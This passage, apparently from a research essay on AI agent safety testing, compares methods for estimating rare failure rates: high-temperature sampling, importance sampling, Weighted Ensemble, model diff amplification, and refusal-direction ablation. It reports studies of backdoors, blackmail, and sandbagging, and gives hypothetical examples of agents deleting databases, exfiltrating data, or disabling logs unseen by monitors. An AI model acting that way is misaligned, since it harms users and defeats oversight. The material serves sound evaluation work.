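Another problem with resuming is that a model may treat text it didn't write in the normal way as someone else's. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages into models' own earlier output. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the passages that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the passage as inserted. In runs that began with seriously harmful actions, it disowned the earlier messages 88% of the time, although there were no genuine runs of that kind for comparison. Hidden formatting tags that the test software added when reloading messages also changed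 the results.

A high-temperature rollout comes from the model's own weights, so it should seem less foreign to the model than these insertions, but its odd tokens could have a similar effect. If the agent backs away from its own strange context, the failure will look rarer than it is. The failure could also look more common than it is. Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and found that the more surprising the token was, the more uncertain the model became about the next one. A resumed agent may therefore behave more randomly than the deployed one, even at a temperature of 1.

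### Replaying the decision from a clean context

To remove the influence of the strange context, a tester can run the task at the deployment temperature until the agent reaches a similar decision, for example when it has listed the folders and is about to choose which to delete. The tester then samples only that decision, many times.

This costs far less than brute-force sampling of whole rollouts. If a decision takes 500 tokens, 30,000 samples cost about $600 at the earlier price, compared with $120,000 for 30,000 complete rollouts (both excluding input charges). A deletion found this way is a failure of the deployed policy itself, so its realism is not in question. The high-temperature rollout is used only to show the tester which decision to examine.

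If the agent doesn't delete the database when run from a cleaned-up context, corruption in the original context may have caused the deletion. But the cleanup may also have removed a coherent, unusual choice that was the real cause. For example, the agent may delete the database only after deciding to skip a backup check, which it does in one run out of 500. A clean context in which it did the check would hide the failure.

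A better approach is to keep the unusual choices and repair the garbled parts with text the model itself generates. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. A tester can repair a garbled note by regenerating it at a temperature of 1 until a version with the intended meaning comes up.

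### Checking the method on a more common failure

The tests so far examine failures one at a time. A tester can check whether high-temperature search works for a particular agent by trying it on a failure common enough to collect from ordinary runs. Suppose the agent deletes log files without permission in 1% of runs. At $4 per rollout, 10,000 ordinary runs would yield about 100 examples for $40,000. The tester then collects another 100 examples at a higher temperature, and reviewers sort all 200 by kind without knowing which temperature produced each one. The share of ordinary-run failures whose kind also appeared at high temperature roughly measures coverage, and the share of high-temperature failures whose kind also appeared in ordinary runs roughly measures realism.

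This is the only one of the four tests that can reveal what the search misses. Its weakness is that it relies on extrapolating from a common failure to a rare one. In the experiments by Xun and colleagues, whether steering reached the required hit rate depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. Steering never failed on profanity or Chinese characters and always failed on mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. A good result for deleted log files might likewise be weak evidence about deleted databases, and even weaker evidence about leaked passwords.

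### How much realism a search needs

The best argument for high-temperature search is that a tester needs only one plausible rollout to learn that the agent can reason its way to deleting a database, however many incoherent ones come with it. In the earlier example, only 24% of the deletions at a temperature of 2 were coherent decisions, but a reviewer who read ten deletions would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one coherent decision.

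Some fixes are worthwhile whether or not the failure would happen in deployment. If a stray space can destroy the database, the agent has permissions it shouldn't have, and removing them also protects against deliberate deletion. Moderate temperatures can also help find failures without producing much nonsense. Beyer and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times each. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply from 61% to 71%, but made no difference with a single reply per request. Howard and colleagues found that higher temperatures also make refusals less reliable.

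The best argument against raising the temperature is that it finds a dangerously biased sample of failures. An agent has to stay coherent to copy data out of a company over 50 careful steps, or to switch off a log before doing something forbidden. A high temperature disrupts such runs and leaves the short, careless failures. A developer who fixes all of those may believe the agent is safe, even though the search never had a realistic chance of finding the others. A monitor trained on the results would also tend to miss them.

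These arguments are compatible, because a search can find real failures without showing that there are no others. A single deletion that a tester reproduces from a clean context is enough to justify a fix. But a thousand high-temperature rollouts with no sign of data theft are very weak evidence that the deployed agent won't steal data. If the theft would take many coherent steps, they are weaker evidence than a thousand ordinary rollouts.

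## Can high-temperature rollouts be corrected to give the deployment rate?

A tester can correct high-temperature rollouts with importance sampling, a standard method. It weights each failure according to how likely the deployed policy was to produce it. The corrected estimate is right on average at any length, but for rollouts of more than a few dozen tokens it can easily need more samples than plain sampling at the deployment temperature. Samplers designed to target one kind of failure do much better. One estimated the rate of harmful chat replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and another estimated probabilities near 1 in a billion. So far, both have worked only on single outputs, not on long agent rollouts.

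### Weighting each failure

At a temperature of 2, the server agent from the first example writes "database" 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% at a temperature of 1. Suppose a tester samples that token 1,000 times at a temperature of 2 and gets "database" 90 times. Each one counts as 1.6/9.0, or about 0.18, of a deletion, a ratio called its importance weight. The weighted total is about 16 in 1,000, which is the 1.6% rate at deployment. This estimate has a typical relative error of about 10%, compared with about 25% for 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1.

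The same steps work for whole rollouts. The tester samples $n$ rollouts from the high-temperature policy $q$, decides which ones belong to the set of failures $S$, and averages their weights, counting every safe rollout as zero:

$$\hat{p}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in S], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The weight of a rollout is a product over its tokens. For a policy sampled at temperature $T$ without truncation,

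$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = p(y)^{1-1/T} \prod_t Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ is the factor that rescales the tempered probabilities at step $t$. The product covers only the tokens the agent writes. A command returns the same results whatever temperature produced it, so the tools' output cancels. Like scoring a single failure, this requires the token probabilities.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, because $q$ cancels:

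$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]\big] = \sum_{y \in S} q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = p(S)$$

### Correct on average and usually wrong

Suppose the deployed agent deletes the database carelessly in 1 run in 100,000, and after a long, careful argument in 1 run in 10,000. A higher temperature raises the rate of careless deletions to 1 in 100, but it disrupts the long arguments, so the rate of careful deletions falls to 1 in a million. A careless deletion therefore has a weight of 0.001 and a careful one a weight of 100.

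In 10,000 high-temperature rollouts, the tester will see about 100 careless deletions and, 99% of the time, no careful ones. The estimate is then 1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low. The other 1% of the time, a careful deletion appears and its weight raises the estimate to 1 in 100, which is about 90 times too high. The estimates average out to the correct rate over many tests, but no single test comes close to it. Most tests err in the dangerous direction, making the agent look safer than it is.

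The tester would get no warning. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which falls when a few samples dominate. Here the 100 careless deletions all have the same weight, so it is 100, the highest possible value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that this number can stay high when the sampler has missed whole groups of failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, object similarly to judging an estimate by the variance of its own samples.

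Longer rollouts have more uneven weights because small per-token differences multiply. The next table assumes that the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so most single-token weights are within about 10% of 1.

| Tokens in the rollout | Median weight | Share of rollouts carrying half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 1 in 1,300 |
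| 10,000 | 2 in 10²² | 1 in 10²³ |

An assumption of 0.1 is generous. For the server agent's three-way choice at a temperature of 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.37.

### What truncation hides

Importance sampling can only count failures that the sampler can produce. With min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, a token at 1 in 10,000 never appears. If a deletion depends on that token, the corrected estimate leaves it out, however many rollouts the tester collects. If instead the deployed agent truncates and the tester's sampler doesn't, the rollouts that the agent couldn't produce get a weight of zero. This wastes those rollouts but doesn't bias the estimate.

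The weights of all rollouts, including safe ones, should average 1. Truncation lowers that average to the deployed policy's chance of using only permitted tokens. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each of 200 steps, the average falls to 0.13, which is easy to notice as long as the weights aren't too uneven. If it removes only one dangerous token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average is 0.9999, which is too close to 1 for this check to detect the truncation.

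### When does a higher temperature need fewer rollouts?

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved how large a sample importance sampling needs for a rare event. The ideal sampler would draw from the behavior posterior $p_S$, the deployed policy's own failures, and the number of rollouts depends on how far the actual sampler is from it:

$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q)}$$

The number of samples needed is close to this, within a margin that on a logarithmic scale is the typical spread of the log weights among real failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition in the limit. The estimate converges if and only if $n$ outgrows the ratio $p_S(y)/q(y)$ for nearly all real failures $y$.

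Plain sampling is the case where $q$ is the deployed policy. That ratio is then $1/p(S)$ for every failure, so a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs on the order of 10,000 rollouts, as common sense suggests. For any other sampler, substituting $p_S(y) = p(y)/p(S)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q) = \ln\frac{1}{p(S)} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

A higher temperature therefore needs fewer rollouts than plain sampling only if the last term is positive. That term is the average, over real failures, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each failure is at the higher temperature than at deployment. If the average is 2, the tester needs about 7 times fewer rollouts (a factor of $e^2$), and if it is −2, about 7 times more.

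Finding more failures isn't enough. The same divergence splits in another way, which Beh and colleagues use in a proof:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q) = \ln\frac{1}{q(S)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S)$$

The last term is the forward KL, the coverage measure from the previous section. In the PosteriorBench profanity task, the system prompt chosen for realism produced profanity in 28% of replies, but its forward KL was 25.1, so correcting its samples would take roughly 300 billion replies. Plain sampling would take about 18,000. The model fine-tuned on real failures produced profanity less often, in 18% of replies, but its forward KL was only 3.1, so correcting its samples would take about 120 replies.

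### A 200-token rollout

Most tokens in a real failure are ordinary, and raising the temperature makes ordinary tokens less likely on average. Suppose the natural log of each one's probability falls by 0.05 (0.05 nats), which makes it about 5% less likely. Over 200 tokens, these losses add up to 10 nats. If the one rare token starts at 1 in 10,000 and becomes 20 times as likely, as it did at a temperature of 1.5 in the earlier example, it gains 3 nats. The net loss is 7 nats, so the tester needs about 1,100 times as many rollouts as with plain sampling.

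| Tokens in the rollout | Rollouts needed at a loss of 0.05 nats per token | Rollouts needed at a loss of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,400 | 550 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 680 |
| 200 | 11 million | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 74,000 |

Plain sampling needs about 10,000 in every row. All of these figures are thresholds, and a precise estimate takes several times more.

A loss of 0.05 nats is realistic for a step with a real choice. At a temperature of 1.5, the loss is 0.045 nats when the server agent chooses between "cache", "logs" and "database", although none of the three is nonsense. The loss is far smaller at steps where the model is nearly certain, about 0.001 nats with the thinner nonsense tail, so the result depends on how many real choices a rollout contains.

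Lowering the temperature helps only a little. If all 200 steps resemble the server agent's choice, the best temperature is about 1.08, which saves about a quarter of the rollouts. With 2,000 such steps, the best saving is about 3%. In the earlier 100-token example, where every failure follows the same path, a temperature of 1.2 gives exactly the same 3.4-fold gain for estimating the deployment rate from corrected samples as for finding failures.

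KL divergence can't be negative, which also limits any sampler's gain on a 1-in-10,000 failure to $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. In a rollout of 100,000 tokens, an average loss of only 0.0001 nats per token would cancel that entire gain. Weighted Ensemble, a method that copies promising partial runs, avoids this loss by leaving the policy unchanged.

Even a sampler that passes the test may not be the best choice when plain sampling is feasible. Beh and colleagues conjecture, based on an example with bell-shaped distributions, that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples to work.

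### A sampler aimed at harmful replies

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to chat models, using a sampler designed to produce harmful replies. To measure how well plain sampling finds such replies, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, took one greedy reply to each, and then drew 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1.

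| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about 1,000 replies per request, after which Qwen looked safer. A small test can therefore miss failures and also rank models incorrectly.

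Some of these failures could again be judging errors. But the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 1 in 50,000 if that rate is the same for every reply. The judge could still be wrong more often on the other models' replies.

To build the sampler, Angell and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave a direction associated with refusing, and they partly removed that direction while the model wrote. Removing more of it produced more harmful replies but also made the weights more uneven, because the sampler moved further from the original model.

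They therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests, pooled the replies, and chose the setting that gave the harmful replies the highest importance-weighted log-probability. This approximately minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q)$, which determines the required sample size. They then used the same setting for all of a model's requests.

With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the failures were flattery and made-up facts. On these questions, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

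The comparison can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, because it used ten thousand plain samples and left out requests where those samples included no harmful reply. The method also gave estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which may be correct, but nobody could check them by sampling.

Even an accurate rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate in deployment. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply rose from an estimated 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful wording. Plain sampling supported the general pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An agent tester who corrects perfectly for temperature on one task still has to repeat the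 work on many others.

### Mixing and switching

Two further devices kept the sampler close to the original model. In mixing, each token comes from a blend of the two models' distributions:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,p$$

In switching, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Every token after the switch has a weight of 1, so the length of the remaining text doesn't make the rollouts' weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues chose $\alpha$, the switching point and the steering strength.

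A tester can apply the same methods to temperature, though neither they nor Yang and colleagues tried it. If each token comes from a blend of 90% the deployed distribution and 10% the distribution at a temperature of 1.5, the loss on a choice like the server agent's drops from 0.045 nats to 0.0007, while the rare token becomes 2.9 times as likely. For a 200-token rollout, the tester would need about 40% as many rollouts as with plain sampling, whereas sampling entirely at 1.5 would take hundreds of times more than plain sampling.

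Mixing is less effective against nonsense tokens, because the blend still gives them a tenth of their high-temperature probability. With the thick tail from the earlier example, the same blend would need more than twice as many rollouts as plain sampling.

Mixing whole rollouts is safer. The tester runs half of them at the deployment temperature and half at the higher one, then weights every failure against the average of the two policies:

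$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}p(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}q(y)}$$

No weight can exceed 2, however long the rollout, so the tester never needs more than about twice as many rollouts as with plain sampling. In the example with two kinds of deletion, the careful deletion's weight falls from 100 to 2. This prevents the large overestimate, but the tester still has to run enough ordinary rollouts to see a careful deletion.

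Switching temperature helps most when the tester knows where the unlikely step comes. If the agent runs at temperature 1.5 for 20 tokens, including the rare one, and at 1 for the other 180, the rollout loses 1 nat and gains 3, so the tester needs about a seventh as many rollouts. Refusals suit this method because they usually come at the start of a reply. But an agent's dangerous choice may come anywhere, and if the tester raises the temperature in one of ten 20-token stretches chosen at random, nearly all of the gain disappears.

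If earlier high-temperature rollouts have shown which decision to examine, the tester can raise the temperature only there in new rollouts and correct for those few tokens. The resulting rate covers only deletions that begin at that decision.

### Events as rare as 1 in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ran small models with one, two or four layers at temperature 0, so all the randomness came from the inputs, which were strings of independently drawn tokens. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token.

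For each model and type of input, "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured the true probabilities of output tokens with 4.3 billion random inputs and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method then had 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to see most of these tokens even once. The best methods were two forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token.

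A different approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail. It was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton think its main advantage is that it doesn't need an example of the event, because some failures may be too hard to find by search. Their results don't carry over directly to agents, whose failures usually involve many tokens and can arise from random choices on a fixed task.

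Yang and colleagues again consider randomness in the output. They fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then sample from the copy. During training they reward a related quantity that they can measure on every output, because the copy almost never produces the event at first and training on the event itself would fail. For the event "this word appears", the quantity is the word's log-probability averaged over all steps. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original at every token, and the training program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

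The method needs no examples of the failure, whereas the steered sampler needs them to find its direction and choose its settings, which is a problem when the failure is extremely rare. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. This would also produce many harmless attempts without the permissions, which only waste samples. Leaving out a real route to the failure is worse, because the estimate would exclude it.

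Tests of the method covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a given token in an output of at most 50 tokens, with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion. Adding up the model's own probabilities for the token at every step gave a precise value to check the results against, even if the token never appeared.

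For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the compute used to train the copy, plain sampling took about 950 times as much compute as the method.

The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in order, the rarest case (about 1 in 800,000) needed 35 times less compute than with plain sampling. The most common case (about 1 in 400) needed roughly 60 times more, because training the copy took far more compute than running the model. Gains were also smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2.

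One of the simpler samplers in these tests resembles a temperature change because it adds the same fixed set of numbers to the logits at every step. It lost more of its advantage than the fine-tuned copy did as the required accuracy increased. In a test with a profanity classifier on Gemma-2, it needed more samples than plain sampling at the stricter accuracy levels. Temperature has only one adjustable number and can't favor a particular word, so it would probably do worse.

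## Which other methods find rare failures, and do they distort the agent less?

Several methods distort the agent less than a high temperature does, and one of them, Weighted Ensemble, doesn't distort it at all. It samples every token from the deployed policy and changes only which partial outputs the model continues. Model diff amplification and logit path extrapolation push the policy in one chosen direction instead of making every unlikely token more likely. Adding random noise to a model's weights is less targeted and has had mixed results. Nearly all the evidence comes from single replies or short pieces of code, so it is uncertain how well any of these methods would work on long agent rollouts.

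### Copying promising partial runs

Weighted Ensemble dates from 1996, when researchers used it to simulate how proteins come together. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model writes many outputs in parallel, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At set points, the software sorts the partial outputs into groups by how close they seem to a failure. It then copies outputs in small groups and drops some from large ones so that each group has about the same number.

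Suppose eight runs of the server agent are about to choose a folder to delete. Seven have checked whether the database is in use, and one has skipped the check. Each group gets four places:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the database | 7 runs with a weight of 1/8 each | 4 runs with a weight of 7/32 each |
| Skipped the check | 1 run with a weight of 1/8 | 4 runs with a weight of 1/32 each |

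If an agent that skips the check deletes the database 20% of the time, using four copies instead of a single run raises the chance of seeing at least one deletion from 20% to 59%. The expected weight of the deletions stays at 2.5%, since it is 1/8 × 20% for the single run and 4 × 1/32 × 20% for the four copies.

The same thing happens in any group. Let $w_i$ be the weight of partial run $i$, $\psi_i$ its chance of ending in failure, $W$ the group's total weight and $n$ its number of places. Each place goes to run $i$ with probability $w_i/W$ and has a weight of $W/n$, so the expected weight of the group's failures is

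$$n \times \frac{W}{n} \times \sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\,\psi_i = \sum_i w_i \psi_i$$

This equals the expected weight before the copying. Between pauses the model samples normally, which doesn't change the expected weight either. The total weight of the failed runs is therefore an unbiased final estimate however the tester forms the groups, as long as the grouping uses only what has happened so far.

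An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble on a tiny story-writing model that, from one opening, wrote a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. The best version of Weighted Ensemble found none only 3% of the time, but its estimates varied so much that they were only as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. The gain in precision was probably this small because copies share their early text, so the toxic stories they produce are not independent observations.

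The grouping rule made a large difference. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic.

The researchers also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per estimate. For requests about illegal goods, which succeeded 0.25% of the time, the average estimate was 26% off, compared with 129% for the steered sampler from the previous section. For two types of request that succeeded 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, the estimates varied by about 20% from run to run, about as much as plain sampling would have (19% and 16%).

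Weighted Ensemble's outputs come from the original policy, so a tester can reuse them if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, three versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The estimate from the steered sampler, which had been steered toward the old definition, was 58% too low.

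With an agent, each copy would need its own files and tool state, as in the earlier test of resuming a rollout. The tester could split runs just after a tool call by sending the model the same history several times. This requires neither the weights nor a temperature setting, so it could work even on closed models that provide neither. The tester would then have to group the runs by the agent's visible actions.

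Splitting helps most when a failure builds up in stages. If a deletion takes four unusual decisions, each with a probability of 10%, it happens once in 10,000 runs, but copying the runs that make each decision keeps a supply of runs that can go on to make the next one. Splitting doesn't help when the deletion depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and no earlier step shows which runs to copy.

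### Exaggerating what training changed

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, uses two versions of a model, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. The software computes both versions' logits at every step and samples from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

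where $\alpha$ is a positive number. If training made a token more likely, amplification makes it more likely still. If training left a token alone, its logit stays the same.

This is a big advantage over temperature. In the earlier one-step example, a temperature of 2 raised the dangerous token's probability to only 0.24%, while nonsense rose to 76%. Suppose training had raised the dangerous token from 1 in a million to its deployed 1 in 10,000 and left the probability of nonsense unchanged. With $\alpha$ at 1, the dangerous token rises to about 1% and nonsense stays at 0.01%.

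Goodfire trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, on medical advice of which 5% was bad. Training on narrow bad data can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers prompted the model as a user who had had enough of their husband and wanted to know what to do, 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful. Setting $\alpha$ to only 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A small $\alpha$ can have this large an effect because the increases multiply over the tokens of a reply.

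The printed examples are readable, but not all are clearly harmful. One recommends getting a gun, while another suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. A stricter judge would have counted fewer failures.

Amplification can also give early warning of what a training run will do. By the end of one reinforcement learning run, OLMo 2 1B complied with a request to say something hurtful in 1 of 100 replies. When that run was 5% complete, none of 50,000 ordinary samples complied, but 1 in 25 amplified replies did. Amplification had detected a real change, though the amplified rate was four times the rate at the end of training.

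In a third test, the model had a backdoor that made it repeat a hateful phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's rate from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. The 1-in-5,000 rate is based on one or two replies in 10,000, so the hundredfold increase is very approximate.

Goodfire recommends the method for detecting behaviors, not for measuring how common they are. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports using it in an investigation of what training changed inside that model.

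The method reveals only what one stage of training encouraged. If the model already had a dangerous habit and safety training made it rarer, amplifying the change would make it rarer still. A tester has to shift the model in the opposite direction to bring out such a habit.

### Working back from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, estimates how often the deployed model fails by using the logit mixing described earlier for weakening safety training. It gives the deployed model's logits a weight of $\lambda$ and those of a less safe version a weight of $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the mixture is the deployed model, and failures become more common as $\lambda$ decreases. The tester measures the failure rate where failures are common enough to count, then extends the trend to $\lambda = 1$.

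The method's developers tested it on Qwen3-4B, using a copy without the internal direction associated with refusing as the less safe version. For each harmful request, they lowered $\lambda$ until the mixture complied at least half the time. They then raised $\lambda$ toward 1, the deployed model, typically sampling 100 replies per setting, until none complied. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as $\lambda$ rose. For example, if the rate is 10% at $\lambda = 0.6$, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 at 1.

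They report needing up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling, but that saving is for sorting requests, not measuring rates. The task was to identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, among those it had refused all 100 times. A method can sort requests well and still get each rate wrong. It can also miss failures that the less safe version seldom produces, as in the numbskull and buffoon example.

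Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the failure rates themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then shifted the logits back past those of the original model until insecure code became common. In their main example, the model has to compare two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because the time it takes can leak information about the secret.

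ALE needs failures from only one setting instead of several, because token probabilities supply the slope of the line. If $s$ is how far the tester has reversed the training and $P(s)$ is the failure rate there, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\ln P(s) = \text{average over failures } y \text{ of } \frac{d}{ds}\ln p_s(y)$$

The software can compute the right-hand side from the two models' probabilities for each failure. One batch therefore gives both the rate and how fast it is changing.

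Each batch had 1,024 labeled rollouts, and choosing the setting took about 2,300 additional unlabeled rollouts. The estimated failure rates went as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

Results varied more for longer functions, where failures take several forms. The next table shows four of the 12 cases, including the two where extrapolation did worst. Overlap is the share of the target model's real failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. An estimate of 1 is exactly right.

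| Measured failure rate | Overlap | Extrapolated estimate ÷ measured rate | Importance-sampling estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1 in 260 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 140 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

With no overlap, importance sampling gave about an eightieth of the measured rate. Extrapolation came within a third of the measured rate, despite using entirely different failures. It can be this accurate only if the failures missing from its data become more common at about the same pace as the ones included. In the second case they apparently didn't, and a tester without direct measurements wouldn't have known.

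### Could a tester extrapolate from high temperatures?

A tester could try the same with temperature by measuring the failure rate at several high temperatures and extrapolating down to 1. The reasoning below is based on the earlier examples, not on an experiment.

The log of a token's odds against the most likely token is exactly linear in $1/T$, by the odds rule, so the natural approach is to plot the log of the failure rate against $1/T$ and draw a straight line. The table does this for the earlier example with the thick nonsense tail, assuming the rates are measured perfectly. In every row, the true rate at a temperature of 1 is about 1 in 10,000.

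| Where the dangerous token comes | Temperatures measured | Extrapolated rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| At the first step | 1.5 and 2 | 13 in 10,000 |
| After 100 coherent tokens | 1.1 and 1.2 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| After 100 coherent tokens | 1.2 and 1.35 | 20 in 10,000 |

The line works only while nonsense is rare. Between temperatures 1.5 and 2, the dangerous token's rate hardly changes, so the line stays almost flat down to 1. After 100 coherent tokens, the rate falls between 1.2 and 1.35, so the line rises toward 1 when it should fall.

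Extrapolation can also underestimate the rate. If most failures at high temperature are slips, the line reflects how quickly slips become rarer as the temperature falls, which is much faster than coherent decisions do. Reichherzer and colleagues note more generally that straight lines for individual tokens don't guarantee a straight line for whole outputs.

Their slope formula should also hold for temperature without truncation, so a single high-temperature batch would give both a rate and a slope. But even an accurate slope at temperature 1.5 won't help estimate the rate at temperature 1 if the curve bends between them.

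For long rollouts, extrapolating from higher temperatures seems to help little. In the 100-token example, the temperatures that give a good estimate make the failure only two to three and a half times as common, so the tester saves few rollouts. Mixing in a less safe model can work over a wider range because both models write coherent text, so failures can become common before the output becomes incoherent.

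### Adding noise to the model

Researchers first added noise to models' weights to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random changes to the weights might disrupt the underperformance before they damaged the ability. They told models to get multiple-choice questions wrong, then added increasing amounts of noise to every weight. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise.

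Across five models and three sets of questions, this ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.07 for models that were trying and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were sandbagging. The model with the highest ratio had been especially good at following the instruction to fail, so it had the most room to improve.

Later results were weaker. In 2025 experiments, adding noise to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B made it more likely to admit that it had followed a hint, or to tell a four-year-old the truth about Santa. Noise helped much less with a model that hid its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. It didn't help at all with greedy decoding, and at a temperature of 1, even the best of 100 random changes helped only a little.

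*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test on two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to underperform unless given a password. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably. Models that were only prompted to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2, so noise seems to work best on behavior that isn't deeply trained into the model.

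All of these experiments looked for hidden abilities or hidden truths, not rare dangerous actions. For finding rare actions, weight noise may have one advantage over temperature. High-temperature sampling adds new randomness at every token, while weight noise creates one slightly different model that stays the same for the whole rollout, so it might behave unusually but consistently. However, the noise isn't directed toward dangerous actions, and the tester has to try many noise levels and random draws, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns takes a lot of compute on long agent tasks.

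### Testing many prompts

The methods described so far mostly search for rare outputs on a given task, while forecasting and prompt search look for unusual prompts on which a model often fails.

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a large deployment. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the bad behavior, take the ten highest, and extrapolate. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the forecast assumes

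$$-\ln Q(n) \propto n^{-k}$$

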